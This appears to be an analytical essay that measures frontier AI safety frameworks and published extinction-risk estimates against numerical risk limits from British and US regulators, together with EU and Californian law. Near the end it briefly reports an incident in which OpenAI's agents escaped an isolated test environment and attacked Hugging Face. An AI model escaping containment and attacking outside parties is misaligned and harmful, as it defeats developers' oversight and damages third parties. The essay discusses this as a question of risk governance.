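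OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could create new risks of "severe harm". The company must "sufficiently minimize" those risks, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the requirements for doing so as stronger than before. The framework has two levels of capability, High and Critical.

OpenAI used the upper level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with restrictions on advanced cyber uses. The capability threshold triggered added safeguards without OpenAI needing to know how likely a serious attack was, but it did not measure how much risk remained afterwards.

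### Low scores for stating a risk tolerance

Other companies' frameworks are no more specific about probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published the evaluation in December 2025 and have since revised it. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

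The median overall score was 18%, with scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic under its older policy. Companies did worse on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the others scored below 10%.

Most of the companies described the harm they wanted to avoid, and Meta scored 75% for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. None of the 12 combined a severity with a probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. OpenAI scored 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

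These scores involve judgement, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers assessed what companies had written down, not what they did. But the finding on probability hardly depends on the scoring, because anyone can search the frameworks for a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds that emerging AI safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management.

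The comparison with nuclear power is a little unfair to the companies, because ONR and HSE, rather than the operators, chose the limits for British reactors. The evaluation partly measures the absence of a numerical limit from a regulator for companies to adopt.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several frameworks use marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to some baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for hazards that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. If an attacker can get the same help from a textbook or a rival's model, withholding a new model protects nobody. They add that the increase should be stated as an absolute number, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

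Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world with the models that rivals are about to release. If it includes every model already available, the baseline risk rises with each release. Suppose ten companies in turn release models that each add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack. Each company could call its own contribution small, but together they have added 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting rivals' expected models too could lead every company to behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

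Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to judge their safeguards relative to competitors'. Under its older policy, Anthropic might have lowered its safeguards if a rival had developed equally dangerous capabilities without such safeguards, because the extra risk from its own model "would be small". Meta promised to stop development if it could not adequately control a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That promise might not cover a model whose dangerous abilities another model already had.

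A fixed baseline avoids this drift because later releases cannot move it. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now suggests comparing a model with "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". But the tenth company in the example would then have to answer for risk that the first nine had created. Clarke and Fleishman dealt with the same problem in radiation by dividing a total risk among many sources, but no authority exists that could assign shares to AI companies.

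### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, which sets out how they must decide whether a risk is acceptable:

- For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. It may add risk estimates but does not have to.
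- At least one tier must lie beyond what its model has reached.
- The company explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin.
- It goes ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The company therefore chooses the limit, although it has to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office. This is a stronger duty than publishing a policy, but it doesn't set a common limit, so two companies could accept quite different risks under the same code.

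California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on the law's list, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

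New York's legislature originally passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments finalised in 2026 brought its wording largely into line with California's, including the lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These figures fix the severity of the harm. Unlike the British limits, they do not say how often such harm may happen.

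| Source | Harm | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, major industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| ONR, nuclear accidents | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
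| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |

The word "material" in California's definition implies that some risks are too small to count, but the law sets no threshold. Congress set none in US workplace law either, and OSHA eventually adopted one from an example in the Benzene decision. An example in a court decision on SB 53 could influence AI developers in much the same way.

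The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. A model that contributed to 1,000 deaths, one at a time, would not meet the 50-death test, although a limit on individual risk might cover those deaths.

Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely. Some already keep their legal documents separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its scaling policy and addresses the statutory definition elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover the Californian law and the EU code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

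### Borrowing numbers from other industries

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a study by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Behrens and Özcan find that in those industries governments commonly define the acceptable risk, companies must show that their products meet it, and inspectors check. For example, US reactor operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the French figure is ten times stricter.

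They also note that such rules often came late. The United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed. They want governments to act on AI before a comparable disaster. Their description of AI oversight as mostly voluntary is now out of date, but companies still choose their own thresholds.

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer objects that, as far as he knows, no major AI company has published an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after its safeguards. MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published his essay, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. He writes that the highest risk the oil industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the odds and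 choose to go. Without an estimate of residual risk, outsiders cannot compare AI with oil refining or spaceflight.

He concedes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure records, while AI companies have only benchmarks. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in discussions at the 2025 AI summit in Paris made the same point. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The participants warned that similar limits would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

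The nuclear example is of limited use to AI developers because they have neither long failure records nor a well-understood theory of their systems. According to Touzet and colleagues, training produces a system whose internal workings even its developers cannot fully explain. Early reactor engineers had few accidents to count, but they could combine the failure rates of pumps and valves with well-understood physics. The MIRI essay describes a similar case from the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientists, decided that he would leave if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million, and his colleagues could calculate whether it was.

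This is a good reason to distrust a claim that an AI system meets a limit of one in a million. It is a weaker reason not to set a limit, because deciding how much risk to allow is a separate task from measuring it, as Mantel and Bryan recognised in 1961. Until someone can measure whether a system meets the limit, its effect would depend on who has the burden of proof. If companies had to show that they met it, as in the industries Behrens and Özcan studied, a strict limit would work much like the Delaney Clause and keep new models off the market until the evidence improved. If a regulator had to prove that a company exceeded it, as OSHA must prove a significant risk, companies could release new models because the regulator would lack the evidence to stop them.

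## Frontier AI measured against the thresholds

Human extinction caused by AI would kill everyone alive, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. EPA and HSE usually have to decide which exposed person to protect, but here everyone faces the same risk. The thresholds also show how much extinction risk would be allowed, even without a forecast of the actual risk.

### The extinction risk that each threshold allows

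HSE's ceiling for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, and its floor is one in a million a year. There are 74 years between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100. If the risk is the same in each of them, the most it can total is:

- at the ceiling: 74 × 1 in 10,000 = 0.74%
- at the floor: 74 × 1 in a million = 0.0074%

HSE's limits apply to each year separately, so they allow a smaller total if the danger falls within a short period. For a risk concentrated in ten years:

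- at the ceiling: 10 × 1 in 10,000 = 0.1%
- at the floor: 10 × 1 in a million = 0.001%

The US thresholds cover a whole lifetime, so the timing of the risk matters less. EPA's presumed ceiling for air pollutants is a total of 0.01%, and FDA's floor is 0.0001%. An extinction risk of 0.5% by 2100 would be under the British ceiling if it were spread evenly over the years, but five times that ceiling if it all fell within ten years. In both cases it would be 50 times EPA's ceiling.

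### Published estimates

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the newest estimate, the median answer from 241 AI models to a survey question about extinction. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. They are probably repeating what people have written, so their agreement adds little evidence.

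The question came from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and that about 10% replied. After AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 people remained.

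The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey, and the mean was about 18%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%.

The answers are hard to convert into a yearly risk of death because the question has no deadline and people might survive "disempowerment". If only half of the median respondent's 10% is for extinction, and that risk is spread evenly over 200 years, it comes to 1 in 4,000 a year, which is still 2.5 times HSE's ceiling for the public. On the same assumptions, an answer of 1% becomes 1 in 40,000 a year, which is in the tolerable band.

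Several well-known researchers give higher figures for a shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

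Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about one half. Both spoke in a series of interviews whose makers admit that their sample is not representative (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it gives no probability.

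In May and June 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of forecasts, estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe could kill between a tenth of humanity and all of it, so an average person's risk of dying in it is between a tenth of the estimated probability and the full probability.

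Older forecasts, from a 2022 tournament, were lower. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among 32 AI experts and 0.38% among 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions.

The table converts these estimates into average yearly risks. The survey conversion treats the whole risk as a risk of death before 2100.

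| Estimate | Yearly risk of death | Multiple of HSE's ceiling for the public |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median: 10% | 1 in 740 | 14 |
| AI researchers, lower quartile: 1% | 1 in 7,400 | 1.4 |
| Hinton: 10% within ten years | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress: 10% | 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 740 | 1.4 to 14 |
| Expert panel, slow progress: 2% | 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 3,700 | 0.3 to 3 |
| AI experts in 2022: 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 4 |
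| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% | 1 in 21,000 | 0.5 |

Most of these figures are above the ceiling, and all of them are at least 27 times the floor.

Sceptics often give no figure for the risk. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He argues that present systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, which is far from the self-sustaining improvement the extinction scenario requires. He expects people, rather than AI agents, to make the major advances for the foreseeable future.

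That view could put the risk in either the tolerable band or the broadly acceptable one. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that nobody will build superhuman AI this century, and thinks it would have a 5% chance of killing everyone if somebody did. The total risk is then 0.5%, which is under the British ceiling but 68 times the floor. To get below the floor without changing the 5%, the sceptic would have to be 99.85% sure that nobody will build it. Some people are that confident, and at least one in twenty respondents to the 2023 survey put the risk at zero or very close to it.

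### Opinions in place of measurements

These figures can be criticised as opinions. Mandel points out that forecasters rely on loose analogies because no past events are similar enough to calculate a frequency from. The FDA's estimates for cattle drugs also involved considerable judgement, but they started from a count of tumours in animals.

There are also doubts about whose opinions the surveys record. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the question. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions, including one about the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* reports that every version had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. This partly answers the complaint about wording, but all three versions still mention extinction to people who might not have raised it themselves. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers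 an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio, though someone can think a 5% risk of extinction is real and still worry more about something else.

Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano tested how much this could matter by supposing that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. In the latest survey, about 75% of respondents gave 1% or more. Under the same assumption, that share would fall to about 50% among everyone AI Impacts invited. The median would be around 1%, still slightly above the 0.74% that the British ceiling allows.

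In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer answer the general objection to quantifying the risk by arguing that sound engineering requires people to put a number on their uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to update it as they learn more. A government that lets development continue without giving a number has still, in effect, judged the risk to be low enough.

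A regulator does not have to believe the high estimates for them to matter. Suppose it gives some weight to the view that the risk is 10% by 2100 and the rest to the view that it is zero:

- 7.4% weight on the first view: 0.074 × 10% = 0.74%, the British ceiling
- 0.074% weight: 0.00074 × 10% = 0.0074%, the British floor

The regulator can call the risk broadly acceptable only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the sceptics are right. Anyone could abuse this reasoning to demand action by claiming that some invention will certainly kill everyone, so there must be good reasons to give the alarming view any weight. For AI, half of the researchers who answered the survey hold that view, so the regulator would struggle to justify giving it a weight of under 0.1%. It could more easily justify a weight of under 7%, because none of those researchers has a record of predicting catastrophes correctly.

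Regulators also disagree widely about risks. The survey's upper quartile is 25 times its lower quartile, while EPA and Texas differ by a factor of more than a thousand over the potency of ethylene oxide. However, EPA and Texas are interpreting health studies of the gas, and the survey's respondents have no comparable studies to draw on.

### Whether expert opinion could prove a significant risk

Even the lowest yearly risk in the table, 1 in 37,000, adds up to 1.2 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life, just above OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000. If Congress let an agency regulate AI once the agency had shown a significant risk, as the Benzene decision requires for workplace chemicals, the estimates would be large enough, but the agency would have to prove that they were sound.

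The plurality accepted cautious assumptions, which leaves some room for expert opinion. Justice Powell would have allowed expert opinion where no known method gave a reasonable estimate. Hinton has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk from AI, which closely fits Powell's condition.

A survey alone would still be weak evidence, because it records researchers' conclusions without their reasons. A court struck down OSHA's limits for 428 substances partly because the agency had not explained its conclusions. In addition, AI Impacts asked about AI in general, but a regulator has to show that a particular rule would reduce the risk.

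The burden of proof raises a deeper difficulty. The plurality required OSHA to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". Suppose an agency is 90% sure that AI poses no risk of extinction and 10% sure that the risk is 10%. It should then put the overall chance of extinction at 1%, ten times OSHA's benchmark. But it also thinks there is probably no risk at all, so it might fail the test. Everyone agreed that benzene was dangerous at some dose and argued about how dangerous it was at lower ones, whereas many AI experts disagree about whether there is any mechanism by which AI could cause extinction. The plurality had no reason to consider such a case, and a court could read its words either way.

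A regulator would have a better chance with a reasoned case that used expert estimates only to fill gaps. The case could start with test results on what models can do and with incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. That incident is good evidence that agents can break through the limits their developers set. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because there is no agreed method for extrapolating from a hacked company to a global catastrophe, comparable to those toxicologists use to extrapolate from high doses to low ones.

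Justice Marshall's objection to waiting for data applies more strongly here, because conclusive data on extinction could never arrive in time to use. A significant-risk test that required observed harm would permit an extinction risk of any size. A test that allowed reasoned expert judgement could work, but its outcome would depend heavily on which experts the court believed.

### What ALARP would require

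If the superforecasters are right and the risk is in the middle band, ALARP would still require every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's value for preventing a death, £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, shows how demanding this would be. For a measure that cuts the total chance of extinction by one in a million:

- 8 billion people × 1 in a million = 8,000 expected deaths prevented
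- 8,000 × £1,336,800 = about £10.7 billion
- with a disproportion factor of 10: about £107 billion

A company could thus have to spend up to £107 billion on a precaution that made almost no difference to anyone's life expectancy. If a measure cut the risk by one percentage point, the benefit alone would be about £107 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The method fails at this scale because the world cannot spend more than it has, and because HSE's value is based on what people in Britain will pay for tiny reductions in their own risk.

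The conclusion for cheap precautions does not depend on these totals. Better containment of agents during tests costs little compared with £10.7 billion, so a developer would have to adopt it if it reduced the risk of extinction by even one in a billion (worth £10.7 million, before any disproportion factor). It is harder to tell whether a given measure reduces the risk at all. Inspectors would normally rely on established good practice, but little exists for the most capable AI systems.

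*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers in other industries build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, from the start of design until the system is retired. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A regulator applying ALARP would ask what else the developer could have done at each stage, including whether it should have trained the model differently or later.

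Delay would count as a sacrifice under the courts' test, which includes time as well as money. Its benefit might also be smaller than its supporters hope if rivals built the same system anyway. The case under ALARP is therefore stronger for precautions that work whatever competitors do than for a pause by one company.

### Extending the limit for 50 deaths to 8 billion

HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Extended to the whole world with a slope of minus one, it becomes:

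1/5,000 × 50 ÷ 8 billion = about 1 in 800 billion a year

This is roughly one in a trillion. At that risk, one extinction would be expected in about 60 times the age of the universe. Mandel notes that Earth has had at least five mass extinctions in the last half-billion years, a natural rate of about 1 in 100 million a year, which is 8,000 times higher than the standard allows.

The one-in-a-trillion figure is so small because the line applies one industrial site's allowance to the whole of humanity. At every point on the line, the yearly chance multiplied by the number of deaths is 0.01, or one expected death per century. HSE based the limit on Canvey Island, where about 33,000 people lived. If every group of 33,000 people in the world had the same allowance, the permitted chance of extinction would be 0.01 ÷ 33,000, or about 1 in 3 million a year. That is only three times stricter than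 HSE's floor for individual risk. The one-in-a-trillion figure is therefore not useful as a limit on AI.

The original point on HSE's line, at 50 deaths, allows a more useful comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Spread evenly over the period, 62% is about 4% a year, roughly 200 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

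Some of those events might kill nobody, and the forecast covers AI everywhere, while HSE's limit covers one site. But if 20 developers were each held to that limit, a 1 in 5,000 chance a year, the industry's total would be 0.4%, a tenth of the forecast. This comparison does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk. The superforecasters, who were the least worried about extinction in 2022, gave the higher figure.

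### One plant and a whole industry

The example of the 20 developers raises the wider objection that HSE set its ceiling for a single large plant, while the estimates for AI cover a whole industry in many countries. Giving each of ten companies its own ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow a total of 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 7% by 2100. The median survey answer of 10% would still exceed that limit, but the 2022 experts' 3% would fall within it.

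A ceiling for each plant usually works because few people live beside ten plants, but a catastrophe caused by any AI company would reach everyone. If the aim is to protect a person, the ceiling should apply to the combined risk from all the companies. Ten companies sharing a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year equally would each be allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year.

HSE compared its ceiling with the risk from one whole activity, road travel, which gives some support for applying the figure to all AI together. The support is limited because nearly everyone uses the roads and can see the benefits.

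### The lives that AI might save

AI might also prevent deaths, for example by speeding up medical research. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He reasons that everyone now alive will die of ageing or disease unless medicine improves dramatically.

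Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing them at once. They lose four years on average, so to break even they need to gain 4.4 years if they survive (40 ÷ 0.9 − 40). If the chance of death were 0.74%, the most the British ceiling allows, a gain of less than four months would be enough. On this view, a fixed ceiling could forbid something that makes nearly everyone's life longer.

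Many AI researchers seem to accept a trade of this kind. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, yet Portfolio reports that 63% were most optimistic about a future where AI develops at the current pace or faster.

The analogy with surgery has two weaknesses. First, a patient can refuse surgery even when the surgeon is right about the odds, but nobody has asked the public to consent to building superintelligence, and some people would prefer 40 fairly safe years to a gamble on a longer life. Second, the analogy compares building superintelligence now with never building it, when the real choice may be between building it now and building it later with better safeguards.

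About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the most generous assumption possible, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

A year of safety work might reduce the risk by the required amount if the risk is 10%, but no delay could if it is 0.38%, because the whole risk is then smaller than the required reduction. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for people who think extinction is unlikely and expect enormous medical benefits. But people who think extinction is unlikely because they doubt how powerful AI will become should also expect smaller benefits.

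HSE's framework leaves room for a government to weigh such benefits, but the first step of EPA's air rules does not.

### 8,000 deaths a year or one shared catastrophe

If 8 billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between 8,000 separate deaths every year and a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies.

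Each person loses just as much in both cases. But a disaster at Canvey would be worse than its death toll because it would also damage communities, and extinction would destroy every community. Regulators also learn from accidents and tighten the rules, which they could not do after extinction. Extinction would also prevent all future births. If a regulator counted ten future generations, each as large as the present one, the total expected loss would be 11 times the expected loss among people alive today.

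Individual limits are weaker still against catastrophes that most people would survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. If current practice continued, they gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Take a 10% chance of exactly one million deaths over five years:

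10% × 1 million ÷ 8 billion ÷ 5 years = 2.5 in a million a year

The individual risk is near the bottom of HSE's tolerable band, although the expected toll is 20,000 deaths a year. A regulator that considered only individual risk would see little reason to act urgently on an event that might kill a million people.

These objections all suggest that the individual limits are too lenient for shared catastrophes, so none of them is a reason to accept an extinction risk above the ceiling. A government could treat the ceiling as the minimum protection it owes each living person, and add stricter limits to protect communities and future generations.

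### People outside the regulating state

About 70 million people live in Britain, less than 1% of the people an AI catastrophe could kill. If a British regulator counted only deaths in Britain, the benefit of reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would fall from £10.7 billion to about £94 million. A US regulator would also have an incentive to undervalue precautions, but a weaker one, because more of the victims would be American.

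A limit on individual risk avoids this problem for extinction. A government that kept one resident's risk of dying in an extinction below 1 in 10,000 a year would also keep everyone else's below that level, even if it cared nothing about people in other countries. The limit does not have this effect for smaller catastrophes that mainly strike other countries.

A national risk ceiling does not give a government power over developers abroad. Britain can stop a chemical works in Essex from exceeding the ceiling, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Texas or Shanghai. Like people who live near a chemical works, most of the world's population is exposed to a risk that others create, but the people near the works can complain to a regulator that answers to their own parliament.
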